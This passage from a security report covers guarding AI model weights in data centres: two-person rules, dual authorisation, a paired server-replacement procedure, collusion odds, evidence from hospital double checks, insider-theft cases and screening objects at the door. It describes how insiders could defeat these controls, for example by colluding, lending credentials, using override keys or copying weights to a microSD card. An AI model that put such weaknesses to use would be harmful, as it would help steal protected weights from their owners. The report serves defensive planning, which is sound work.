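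The Department of Energy's current security order, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), is much less specific and contains no two-person rule. It was approved on 5 August and replaced eight earlier orders. Its stated aim is to move from uniform, prescriptive methods to measures suited to each site's risks. Contractors must still keep nuclear material under surveillance, but they choose the methods in a site plan that a federal official approves. The order mentions the 2011 standard only as a guide to sorting material into categories.

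Nuclear sites may well keep working in pairs. A site can put the two-person rule in its plan, which then has the force of a departmental order, and existing contract requirements apply until the department changes the contract. But a data centre operator can't cite the new order as proof that nuclear sites must use two people, and has to justify the rule by its effects instead.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, has tried the rule in data centres. After the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the agency's files in 2013, its director, Keith Alexander, introduced two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The rule was meant for a future insider who might target the racks. It would probably not have stopped Snowden, a system administrator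 who copied files through his computer access.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General later visited four NSA sites and reported its findings in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), now declassified with many deletions. The NSA followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter the rooms, but at three of the four sites the auditors found unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment inside. The agency also had no guidance on managing keys. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency had still not properly implemented the two-person controls, and *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) listed the same failing again. An AI company should therefore expect the two-person rule to take years to implement, even with cleared staff and an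 order from its leadership.

### The ability to detect a wrong act

Official definitions use "two-person integrity" and "dual authorization" inconsistently. NIST's definition of two-person integrity, as quoted in software vendor DriveStrike's *Two-Person Integrity*, requires only that two authorised people be present. NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization*, a term most engineers would take to mean two approvals, includes the condition that each person can detect incorrect procedures. Nextgov likewise explained the NSA's rule for entering a room as one employee approving another's access to information. Anyone comparing policies has to check what the two people must do, whatever the policy is called.

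Without the detection condition, a second person adds no protection. To detect anything at a rack, each person must first be able to see the other's work. Neither can see through the rack, so they have to move round it together, as an escort and a visitor do. The March 2026 draft of the SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues) requires two authorised people in a Red Zone at all times, but doesn't require them to see each other or understand each other's work. Two strangers working forty rows apart would meet this requirement. An operator that adopts the standard should add the Department of Energy's conditions on view and training.

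Both people also need enough knowledge to notice when the other does something wrong. A trainee paired with a senior engineer probably can't do this, so the pair protects only against the trainee, even though the engineer could do more damage. Written steps partly make up for the trainee's lack of knowledge, much as a list of expected panels and ports helps an escort. If the steps list only the removal of four screws and two cables, the trainee can tell that the engineer shouldn't be plugging anything in.

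A witness can't catch every wrong act by watching. If a technician updates a server's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the machine, the witness can read the version number on the screen but can't tell what the file contains. The server therefore has to check that the file carries a valid digital signature, which two people elsewhere should have approved. The witness still has to make sure that the technician doesn't bypass this check by clipping a programming tool directly onto the firmware chip.

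### Escorting, pairing and dual authorisation

These three controls all involve two people, but they protect against different things.

| | Escorting | Two-person integrity | Dual authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is authorised | The escort only | Both people | Both people |
| Who checks whom | The escort watches the visitor | Each watches the other | One reviews what the other wants to do |
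| Where they are | Together on the floor | Together at the machine | Anywhere |
| Control in the SL5 Standard | PE-2(3) | PE-2(3) | AC-3(2) |
| Example | A vendor's engineer repairs a valve | Two technicians replace a server | Two custodians approve the release of a key |
| Typical failure | The escort is dishonest | The two collude, or one stops paying attention | The second person approves without reading |

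A visitor cannot be one of the two people. Under an older Department of Defense manual on nuclear weapons, an escorted person near a weapon does not count as having access to it, because the escort is there to prevent access. The visitor also cannot tell whether the escort is following the site's procedures. If "authorized individuals" in PE-2(3) means SenL-5 holders, as the rest of the control suggests, a visit by a vendor's engineer needs two of them as well as the engineer. This is easy to miss because PE-2(3) puts the escort and two-person rules in one control.

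Dual authorisation applies to commands and decisions. Under AC-3(2), the organisation chooses which actions need two people's approval, with emphasis on those that involve protected models or the keys to them. If the action concerns weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation particularly important because private vetting is limited. They want technology to enforce it, either through a workflow that waits for several approvals or through "split knowledge", in which each person holds part of a secret and neither part works alone.

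Google uses dual authorisation for its production services. An employee who wants access must give a business reason, and another authorised person must approve it. Employees then work through intermediary software that accepts only a fixed set of commands, and risky ones, such as deleting data or turning off a service, need a second approval. The employee and the approver do not have to be in the same place for either approval.

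Approval doesn't physically limit what a technician does at the rack. Two managers may approve replacing one drive, but the technician can still remove two. A witness at the rack can't see a command that an administrator sends from another city. A site that protects model weights therefore needs both approval and a witness, and replacing a failed server uses both.

### Replacing a failed server

Suppose monitoring software reports that a server holding model weights has failed. An engineer opens a work order that names the rack, the server's position and serial number, the replacement part, and each step of the job. Someone else approves it. The remote operations team then moves any remaining work to other machines and withdraws the failed server's decryption keys. Withdrawing keys and releasing a machine from the Weight Enclave both require dual authorisation because they involve the weights.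 If the server is too badly damaged to confirm that it has cleared its memory, the work order should record this.

A dispatcher who will not do the work assigns the two technicians, ideally at random from the qualified people on duty, and tells them shortly before the job. Neither may trade places with anyone. One does the work and the other witnesses it. Both read the work order before they set out, because otherwise the witness could read out a step that isn't in it and the technician would have no reason to object.

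At the entrance, both technicians present their badges and pass the other identity checks. The door system should open only after identifying two people on the work order, and it should raise an alarm if only one of them reaches the floor. The first technician through the vestibule waits within view of a guard until the second arrives.

The rack has its own lock, which needs a credential from each of the two people. Ordinary cabinet locks already provide most of the parts. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, describes locks that connect to a building's card system or read a fingerprint, and software that flags a rack opened at an odd time of day. The two-person rule also needs a controller that requires credentials from two different people within a few seconds of each other. The controller should check the work order too. Google calls this "task-based access control" for its secure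 rack enclosures, which only someone with a valid, time-limited reason can open.

A rack lock that needs two credentials stops one person from opening the rack on impulse, but one technician may lend the other a card. At least one of each person's credentials should therefore be something that can't be lent, such as a fingerprint. Many electronic locks also have a mechanical key for power failures, and whoever holds it can open the rack alone, so the key should be kept in a box that takes two people to open. The lock must cover the back door and side panels as well as the front. Once the rack is open, the lock can't detect whether both people have stayed.

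The witness reads out each step, the technician repeats it and carries it out, and the witness confirms it before reading the next. They begin by comparing the serial number on the server with the one on the work order. Operators can also flash a light on the right machine, which helps in a row of identical ones, but whoever controls the light remotely could direct the pair to the wrong server. During the work, the witness watches the technician's hands, the open ports, and anything that goes into or comes out of the rack. If a bolt has seized or a cable's location doesn't match the order, they stop, as an escort would, until the engineer has changed the order.

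When the old server comes out, the witness records its serial number and those of the drives inside, and the witness and technician together put it in a locked container. They also record the replacement's serial numbers before it goes in. The remote team then cryptographically verifies the new machine's identity and software before any key reaches it. This check catches some substitutions that two technicians would miss, because a tampered server can look exactly like a good one.

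Finally, the pair close the rack, and each tries the handle. Both sign the record under their own login. Each signature should mean "I saw these steps", so a witness who looked away during a step has to be able to write that down without trouble. Security staff can later check the record against badge and camera data. The physical work might take half an hour, and the reading and recording perhaps another ten or fifteen minutes. The job also takes up the second person's time.

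### When one of the pair has to leave

If one technician needs the toilet or takes a phone call, both stop work, close and lock the rack, and leave the floor, because the rule is meant to prevent anyone from being there alone. Fire safety rules don't allow the doors to hold people inside, so the system can't stop one technician from walking out. It can sound an alarm when only one person is left on the floor.

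If a technician needs to leave while a heavy server is halfway out of the rack, the pair can't close the rack, so the technician waits for a replacement. The dispatcher chooses the replacement because, if the pair could choose, two colluders could use an illness as a pretext to work together. The replacement reads the completed steps, checks the open rack against them, and signs for the job from that point only.

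An emergency overrides these rules. President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* allows even a nuclear weapons team to break the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to people or to the weapon. War plan exercises don't count as emergencies. If a technician collapses beside an open rack, the partner gives first aid and calls for help. Meanwhile, the control room can withdraw the keys from the machines in that rack, and a fresh pair inspects them before they return to service. Some computing time is lost, but the partner can help the technician without having to guard the rack.

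### Which jobs need two people

At nuclear sites, the Department of Energy's 2011 standard required two people for routine work only in areas that held material in the two highest categories. The categories depend on how much material there is and how easily someone could make a weapon from it. For plutonium in its purest forms, the lower of the two starts at 400 grams.

The department also considers "roll-up", in which an insider collects small quantities from several places. One worked example in the standard has three areas, each holding too little for the higher categories. Together they hold 597 grams of the most attractive plutonium and 4,260 grams of a less attractive form, which counts for a third:

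597 + 4,260 ÷ 3 = 2,017 grams

The threshold for the highest category is 2,000 grams, so the three areas together need the strictest protection. Moving 200 grams elsewhere would bring their total below the threshold.

If an operator divides a model over eight drives, no single drive holds a usable copy, but a technician who replaces drives alone every week could eventually collect all eight. When deciding whether one person can do this job, the operator should therefore consider what that person could gather over several months of ordinary work, as well as what is inside the machine today.

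On that test, a reasonable division of the work might look like this:

| Job | People | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a rack that contains weight hardware | Two | Drives, ports and accelerators are within reach |
| Carrying encrypted drives between sites or enclaves | Two | One drive may hold a whole model |
| Servicing devices that store decryption keys | Two | A key can unlock many drives at once |
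| Repairing locks, cameras or tamper sensors on weight racks | Two | A disabled sensor helps a later theft |
| Replacing a switch or server in a separate room without weights | One | There are no weights to copy |
| Servicing cooling plant outside the hall | One, or two if sabotage is a main concern | The plant holds no data, but the machines depend on it |

The SL5 Standard is stricter. PE-2(3) covers all Red Zones, which include the whole SL5 Network and the Weight Enclaves inside it. AI models run research experiments on machines outside the Weight Enclaves but still in a Red Zone, so even a technician replacing a fan on one of those machines needs a second person.

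Separating the racks that hold weights from the others reduces the number of jobs that need two people. Suppose a hall has 400 racks, 80 of which hold weights, and each rack needs ten jobs a year. If the racks stand together and have no individual locks, anyone who enters can reach the weights, so all 4,000 jobs need a pair. If the operator puts the 80 racks in their own room, only 800 jobs do. Good rack locks in a shared hall provide part of this benefit, but people working nearby can still study the locks or reach cables overhead.

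The saving is smaller at sites that do little besides training or running frontier models, since most of the racks there hold weights at some point. The operator can still move power equipment, office servers and storage for public data elsewhere. The operator must also maintain the separation. If engineers borrow an ordinary rack for a weekend and load a checkpoint onto it, that rack becomes weight hardware, and the people who maintain it may not know.

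Technology can sometimes replace the second person. The Department of Energy's standard accepted video detection or similar systems if the site tested them extensively and an alarm and response would come before anyone reached the material. Few cameras in a data hall could meet the second condition, because the SL5 Standard allows guards five minutes to respond to an intrusion alarm where protected material is in the open, and a technician can pull out a drive in seconds.

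An automatic response from the machine is fast enough. Google (2024) describes systems that combine signals such as a rack door alarm and an opened server case. When the combination looks dangerous, the affected services can shut down and wipe sensitive data, and the network can cut off the rack. Google concludes that an attacker who gets to a machine can't extract any data. That is a strong claim for a company to make about its own defences, and it holds only if the sensors work and nobody has marked the opening as approved maintenance. Such a system would be a good addition to the two-person rule, and could replace it for low-risk jobs.

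### How often two colluders meet

Two-person integrity fails if both people are in on the theft. How likely that is depends largely on who chooses the pairs.

Suppose a site has 60 technicians and two of them are colluding. The number of different pairs is:

60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770

Only one of these is the bad pair, so a random draw produces it once in 1,770 pairings on average. The chance that it occurs at least once in 1,000 pairings is:

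1 − (1 − 1/1,770)^1,000 ≈ 43%

If technicians choose their own partners, the chance is 100%, because the two colluders will simply choose each other on the first suitable day.

The general formula takes two steps. If *k* of *N* technicians are colluding, the chance that the first person drawn is one of them is *k/N*. That leaves *k* − 1 colluders among *N* − 1 people, so the chance that the second is also a colluder is (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Multiplying the two gives:

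P = k(k − 1) / N(N − 1)

With *k* = 2 and *N* = 60, this is 2/3,540, or 1/1,770 as before. A third colluder triples the risk to 1 in 590, and the chance of at least one bad pair in 1,000 pairings rises to about 82%.

Having fewer paired jobs also makes the two colluders less likely to be paired within reach of the weights. In the hall with 400 racks and 4,000 paired jobs a year, the probability of this would be about 90%. With the weight racks in their own room and 800 paired jobs a year, it would be about 36%. Separating the weight racks therefore makes the rule more effective as well as cheaper.

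*N* is the number of people who could be assigned to the job, which may be far below the number on the payroll. If four qualified technicians work the night shift and two of them are colluding, random pairing will put those two together in one job out of six on average. Colluders therefore have good reason to ask for the same quiet shift, and a site that randomises pairs but lets people swap shifts freely makes this easy to arrange.

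Keeping the access list short is otherwise good practice, but it has a mixed effect on two-person integrity. If a team of 12 contains two colluders, random pairing puts them together once in 66 pairings on average, more often than in a larger team. However, a small team is less likely to contain two dishonest people in the first place. If each person is 99.9% likely to be reliable, independently of the others, the chance of at least two unreliable people is about 1 in 590 in a team of 60 and 1 in 15,000 in a team of 12, so the small team is safer. The choices are no longer independent if an intelligence service recruits one technician and asks for help finding a second. It may well do so, and in a close team of 12 the first recruit will know which colleagues have debts.

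### What rotation and late assignment add

NIST's catalogue recommends rotating the people who carry out dual authorisation, to reduce the risk of collusion. The same advice applies to pairs working at a rack. In a permanent pair, each person learns when the other stops watching and has time to work out whether the other might agree to collude. With rotation, an insider who wants a reliable accomplice has to approach several colleagues, any of whom might report it.

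Late assignment makes it harder for colluders to plan, as it does with escorts. If they learn of their pairing a week ahead, they can prepare tools for a particular machine and arrange a buyer or a courier. If they learn ten minutes ahead, they have to bring the tools to work every day in case they get the right job, and risk discovery at the entrance each time. If only one job in ten involves the machine they want, the chance that they are paired on it at least once in 1,000 randomly assigned jobs is about 5%, compared with 43% for being paired on any job.

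Some people should not be eligible for selection to a two-person team. A Department of Defense directive barred people with Sigma 14 access from two-person teams that could reach a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might get round a weapon's safeguards against unauthorised use. *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) replaced that directive in December 2024, but the reasoning still applies. In a data hall, the engineer who designed a rack's tamper sensors knows best how to defeat them, so that engineer should not be one of the two people who open the rack.

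Colluders who are willing to wait can partly defeat random pairing. At ten paired jobs a day, two colluders among 60 technicians can expect to be paired within about six months, and an intelligence service that has spent years placing them can wait that long. The 43% figure should therefore not reassure anyone much. Random pairing still delays the colluders, during which time monitoring or a change of heart might expose the plot, and it limits how many chances they get.

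The dispatcher is another weak point, since whoever controls the random draw can pair any two technicians. Software can make the draw and keep a record that the dispatcher can't edit, and any manual change should need a second person's approval. Even then, a technician can collude with someone who isn't in the draw, such as an administrator who creates a false fault on the target server or a guard who ignores an alarm. Random pairing also doesn't help when an honest partner fails to notice what the other technician is doing.

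## What a second person catches and what the rule costs

Nobody appears to have published a trial, in any data centre, that measures how often an honest witness at a server rack misses a wrong act. The NSA would have been a good place for one, since it had at least 1,000 system administrators when it adopted its two-man rule, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). Its auditors later checked whether the rule was in force, but that doesn't show whether a second person catches anything.

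The closest evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals have had two nurses check certain drugs for decades and researchers have counted the mistakes. A nurse who gives the wrong dose has usually made an honest error, so the results apply more directly to a technician who pulls the wrong drive by accident than to one who steals a drive.

### Double-checking in hospitals

The evidence for double-checking is weak overall. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found thirteen studies, only three of them good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. No study examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade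 Providers From Using Them*, agreeing that good studies were scarce but arguing that hospitals should still use double checks selectively.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a large observational study, suggests why the benefit of double-checking is hard to find. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital and recorded 5,140 doses. The hospital required a second nurse for 3,563 of these, and one nearly always took part. But only 36 of the required checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

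The required checks made no clear difference to the odds of an error (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data fit anything from a useful reduction to a modest increase. When the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Those nurses may have been more careful in general, but people may also check better when they see a reason to.

A check at a rack is primed if the technician reads out a serial number while the witness nods. The witness should instead read the number from the server's label without hearing it first, then type it into a device that compares it with the work order. This takes a few seconds.

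*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a more direct test. In 41 simulations, pairs drawn from 82 nurses gave medicines, and the researchers planted errors among them. Each pair used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order. The last column below adds a calculation of the share of errors a pair would catch if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. If each nurse misses a share *m* of errors, both miss a share *m*², so together they catch 1 − *m*².

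| Nurses | One checker caught | Two independent checkers caught | Two would catch if their misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, the second nurse provided only about half of the possible gain, probably in part because some errors are hard for everyone to see. The less experienced nurses showed no significant gain from the second check. They caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair, a sign of social loafing (making less effort because someone else shares the task). A second signature may therefore add little protection when a data centre pairs two new technicians.

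Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, likewise found that two nurses caught more errors than one in a simulation, though many errors got past both. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a more encouraging trial, in which adverse events fell when emergency doctors regularly reviewed each other's cases, mainly because there were fewer near misses. Each doctor could have handled the case alone and was expected to comment on the other's decisions. Two technicians who can each do the repair and stop it come closest to that arrangement.

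The wording of a checklist can matter as much as the second person. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a simulation in which second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that told them to verify the patient's identifiers. A witness's list should therefore say "compare the serial number on the label" rather than "confirm correct server", which a witness can agree to without looking. The list should also be short, because in another simulation, reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

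*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists reasons nurses skip or rush checks: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't needed. That belief may be the hardest of these to overcome in a data hall, where a witness could spend an entire career watching only honest repairs.

### When two people do less than one

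Social loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which people monitored an automated system, alone or with a teammate, while doing other tasks. Teammates who expected researchers to judge only the team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the two teammates' results were no better than one person's. When teammates expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and teams did better than individuals.

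These were laboratory tasks, and people who know that researchers are watching them may loaf less than usual. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Linda Onnasch, who studies loafing, predicted a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. A night shift of server repairs fits that description well.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when US nuclear sites were hiring guards, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could leave a site less secure. People may loaf (social shirking), they may take more risks because they feel protected (overcompensation), or one component's failure may bring down all the others (common-mode error). Any added guard could be the insider, just as a second engine, which helps an aircraft if the first one stops, could also catch fire.

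In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested these ideas in a computer simulation. As the simulated site hired more guards, security rose but then fell before reaching the target, because infiltrators joined too. Shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation alone didn't cause a decline, but it left the site more exposed to infiltrators. The decline follows partly from the model's assumption that a site's capacity to supervise its guards stays fixed as their number grows. Ghaffarzadegan also relays objections to Sagan, including Yellman's view that Sagan's article overstated the pitfalls of redundancy.

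Sagan's point about added insiders applies to two-person integrity only if people don't follow the rule. Suppose an operator doubles its team from 10 technicians to 20 to pair them, and each technician independently has a 99.9% chance of being reliable. The chance that the team contains at least one unreliable person rises from 1% to 2%, but the chance that it contains at least two is only about 0.02%. If the rule holds, a theft at the rack needs two dishonest people or a witness who misses it, but if technicians routinely work alone anyway, the operator has doubled the number of people who could steal.

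### Insider cases from guarded sites

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects security failures from nuclear plants, banks, armies and bodyguard units. Most of these cases involve malice, unlike those in the hospital studies. Bunn and Sagan chose them for their lessons, so the cases can show how protection fails but not how often.

They also quote two figures from a RAND database, published in 1990, of insider crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites. Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts, and conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes. A rule that stops lone insiders would prevent fewer than nine crimes in ten, because some thieves who had no need for a partner would look for one if they had to. Still, forcing most thieves to recruit a colleague gives that colleague a chance to report them.

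Some thieves would still succeed under a two-person rule, because the two people can conspire. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired and killed her. One was a long-standing favourite and the other was new to the unit. Officials had strengthened her security after death threats, but had planned for an attack from outside.

Coercion is harder to guard against. Northern Bank in Belfast needed two managers to open its vault, so in 2004 robbers took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Applegate (2014), in slides from an internship at Sandia National Laboratories, pairs this robbery with the 1983 Brink's-Mat gold theft near Heathrow, where robbers forced two guards to open doors that needed two keys and two combinations. Applegate hypothesises, but doesn't test,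 that two-person control improves protection against insiders but may weaken it against coercion. A data centre can reduce this risk by having people at another site control the decryption keys, so that technicians on the floor can't release them even under threat.

Colleagues may also notice a warning sign and say nothing. Between 2002 and 2008 Sharif Mobley did maintenance at five US nuclear plants, with unescorted access outside their most vital areas. He called non-Muslim co-workers "infidels" and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it, though the rules required them to. In 2010 Yemeni authorities arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan list friendship, family ties and union solidarity among the reasons people don't follow security rules. A witness who has worked with the same technician for years has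 more of these reasons than one who met the technician that morning. Changing partners should therefore make it easier for honest witnesses to object, as well as making collusion harder.

The experiments on loafing suggest that a site can keep witnesses attentive by testing them as it tests escorts, for instance by putting a wrong serial number in a work order, and then telling each witness privately how they did. Such tests have to use machines without model weights and come as a surprise. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant, a security contractor's managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses.

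A site would need many tests to estimate precisely how often witnesses catch errors. If they catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. The site could also plant wrong serial numbers in one-person jobs to compare how often errors are caught with and without a witness, a comparison nobody has yet published.

### Deterrence and detection

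A second person can prevent a theft without noticing anything, because a thief who expects a witness may decide not to try. Suppose success is worth *G* to the thief, being caught costs *L*, and the thief believes the chance of being caught is *p*. The attempt looks worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

which is the same as:

p < G / (G + L)

For a technician who would earn $1 million from a wrong act and would value the loss of career and freedom at $4 million, the threshold is 1/5, so even a poor witness who catches a third of wrong acts should be enough. If a foreign state offers $10 million, the threshold rises to 10/14, or 71%, which is higher than the rate at which a single nurse caught errors in the 2026 trial. These sums are invented, and few people make such decisions with a formula, but the example shows why deterrence should work better on an opportunist than on someone backed by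 a state. It works worst on a coerced worker, who may fear the people making the threats more than prison.

The hospital detection rates could be too high or too low for a data centre. They could be too high because a thief, unlike a nurse who makes a mistake, waits until the witness looks away. They could be too low because plugging in an unlisted device is easier to notice than a misplaced decimal point. Deterrence is even harder to measure, since a technician who thought about stealing and decided against it leaves no record. An operator has better reason to expect a witness to catch visible mistakes than to assume any particular detection rate against a trained spy.

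### From failed hardware to staff on shift

The cost depends first on how often machines fail. Guo and Tomlinson write that failures in AI data centres occur daily, sometimes hourly, but don't give a rate per machine. An older figure comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model. Over 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected interruptions, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems:

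419 × 0.78 ÷ 54 ≈ 6 a day

At the same rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 37 interruptions a day. Newer hardware may be more or less reliable, and an interruption doesn't always need a repair, so the example below is only a rough guide.

Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, with 40 faults a day. Staff clear 10 remotely, which leaves 30 visits a day. One technician needs 45 minutes per visit. A pair needs 60, because the witness reads out and records each step. Each technician does six hours of repairs in an eight-hour shift. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes five employees, including cover for holidays and training.

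| | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a day | 30 | 30 |
| Minutes per visit | 45 | 60 |
| Staff-hours a day | 22.5 | 60 |
| Technicians on each shift | 2 | 4 |
| Employees in total | 10 | 20 |

The job takes 2.7 times as many staff hours, because it needs a second person and also takes longer. At $150,000 per employee, the ten extra people cost $1.5 million a year.

Faults don't arrive at neat intervals, so repairs also have to queue. Allowing for breaks, a visit takes up 60 minutes of one technician's shift or 80 minutes of a pair's. Either way the site has two crews on duty, as two technicians or as two pairs. If *S* is the time per visit and *ρ* is the share of the time that crews are busy, the standard formula for random arrivals and widely varying job lengths gives:

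average wait = S × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

Having technicians work in pairs instead of alone raises the share of time they are busy from 62.5% to 83%, and the wait before they start on a fault from about 38 minutes to about three hours. Because the job itself also takes longer, each failed server is out of use for about 2.7 extra hours. With 30 failed servers a day and eight accelerators in each, the site loses roughly 650 accelerator-hours a day, or 0.03% of its capacity. At an assumed $2.50 per accelerator-hour, the loss is about $600,000 a year. A third pair on each shift would cut the wait to under 20 minutes, but would cost more than the computing time it saved was worth.

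This loss is small only if the training run continues without the failed server. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed machine can start a cascade that halts a run lasting weeks. If all 100,000 accelerators stood idle for the extra 2.7 hours, a single fault would cost about $675,000. So before adopting the rule, an operator needs spare servers already running and software that restarts the job on them from a recent checkpoint.

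### Fewer visits to the floor

An operator can also reduce the number of paired visits. The options differ greatly in how much computing time they cost.

Batching means saving up repairs and doing several in one visit. If 15 of a pair's 60 minutes go on entry and preparation, five repairs take four hours in one visit instead of five hours in five. Across 30 repairs a day this saves 12 staff-hours, worth about half a million dollars a year, and people enter the hall six times instead of 30. But failed servers wait longer. The average number out of service is the number of failures per day multiplied by the average wait in days:

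| Repairs take place | Servers out on average | Lost computing per year |
|---|---|---|
| As faults arise, with pairs | 5 or 6 | $1 million |
| Once a day | 15 | $2.6 million |
| Once a week | 105 | $18 million |

Even daily batching costs more in lost computing than it saves in wages, so the reason to do it has to be security. Batching gives two colluders fewer chances to be paired, but when they are, they have five servers to work on. Four hours is also a long time to watch someone else work, so the two technicians should swap roles between repairs.

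An operator can avoid all repair visits for a while by leaving failed servers switched off. But at 30 faults a day, more than a fifth of the servers would be off after three months if each fault hit a different one. Leaving them off is practical for hardware near the end of its life, or for a few weeks when no qualified pair is available. The operator still has to guard the drives inside the failed servers.

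Remote diagnosis has a better balance of benefits and drawbacks. If staff could clear 20 of the 40 faults without a visit, paired work would fall from 60 staff-hours a day to 40, and the servers would return to use sooner. Better diagnosis also prevents second visits after someone replaces the wrong part. But staff work through the server's management controller, a small computer that runs even when the server is off, and Guo and Tomlinson list attacks on this controller among the threats to AI data centres. Remote commands that could expose weights should need dual authorisation, because otherwise an administrator could run them without the oversight a technician has on the floor.

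Robots could do simple, repetitive swaps. Robotic arms have handled cartridges in tape libraries for decades, but working on a server full of cables and coolant lines is much harder. A robot can't be bribed, but whoever controls its software can make it remove a drive, and people still have to repair the robot.

Separating the racks that hold model weights from the others uses no computing time. If only a fifth of the 30 visits involve those racks, the six paired visits take 12 staff-hours and the 24 single visits take 18. The total of 30 staff-hours is half what it would be if every visit needed a pair.

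### The objection that pairs slow repairs

Operators already make this complaint about escorts. *Physical security* (Heslin and Lawrence, 2019), a report for the data-centre research firm Uptime Institute, found that escorts improve security and reduce policy violations but take up staff time. Many operators thought that vetted and trained vendors posed no major risk and that escorting them wasn't worth the expense. The institute's records give this view some support, since in nearly 20 years of collecting incident reports it had not recorded one outage caused by malicious action.

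Outages are a poor measure of theft, however, because someone who copies a drive has good reason to leave the machines running. Heslin and Lawrence also attribute more than 60% of outages to human error, including maintenance on the wrong equipment. A second person who independently checks the serial number could prevent some of these outages. An operator could recover part of the rule's cost this way even if none of its technicians were dishonest.

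The cost is also modest for a site of this size. In the example, wages and lost computing cost about $2.1 million a year. If a stolen model would cost the developer $1 billion, the rule breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of theft by 0.21 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the decision depends on a judgement about how likely theft is.

Finding the people is the harder problem. Panellists in SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says* (2026) said that two-thirds of new data centres are going up in remote areas, where highly skilled workers can be especially hard to find. Managers who can't fill the second post will be tempted to make an exception and let one technician go in alone. Bunn and Sagan warn that managers are often tempted to tell employees to bend security rules to meet a deadline. The operator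 can decide in advance to keep the server off until a second qualified person arrives. At the prices assumed here, leaving one server idle for 12 hours costs $240.

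## Phones, tools and storage drives crossing the door

A witness can watch a technician's hands, but can't see into a pocket or tell an ordinary USB cable from one with a hidden chip, so operators also control which objects enter and leave the data hall. At entry, guards look for anything that could record, transmit or attack a machine, and at exit they look for anything that could hold data. A failed drive is the riskiest object because there is a good reason to remove it.

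### What people bring in

| Object | What it could do on the floor | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Photograph screens, record speech, store a terabyte, or connect an isolated machine to the internet through a cable | Locker outside the vestibule |
| Smart watch | Record sound, hold files, transmit | Locker, and clocks on the walls |
| Smart glasses | Film whatever the wearer looks at | Locker, and a plain pair for people who need lenses |
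| Camera | Photograph layouts, labels and locks | A site camera that stays on the floor |
| USB stick, cable or memory card | Carry malware in or data out | Ban on personal items, and blocked ports |
| Vendor's laptop | Run hostile software on the machine it services, or take its logs away | Diagnostic laptop that the site owns |
| Tools | Open panels that aren't part of the job, or hide storage in a hollow handle | Tools that the site issues and counts |
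| Spare part | Carry altered firmware or an extra chip | Inspection, then a sealed kit |

Attackers have long used USB devices to get malware into networks with no outside connection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting AI companies' research ideas (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), cites a count of 17 malware frameworks that got in this way over 15 years.

The smallest storage is the hardest to find, but it is also slow. A microSD card is about the size of a fingernail and can hold a terabyte, enough for the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. If it writes 100 megabytes per second, filling it takes:

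1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 100 megabytes per second = 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes

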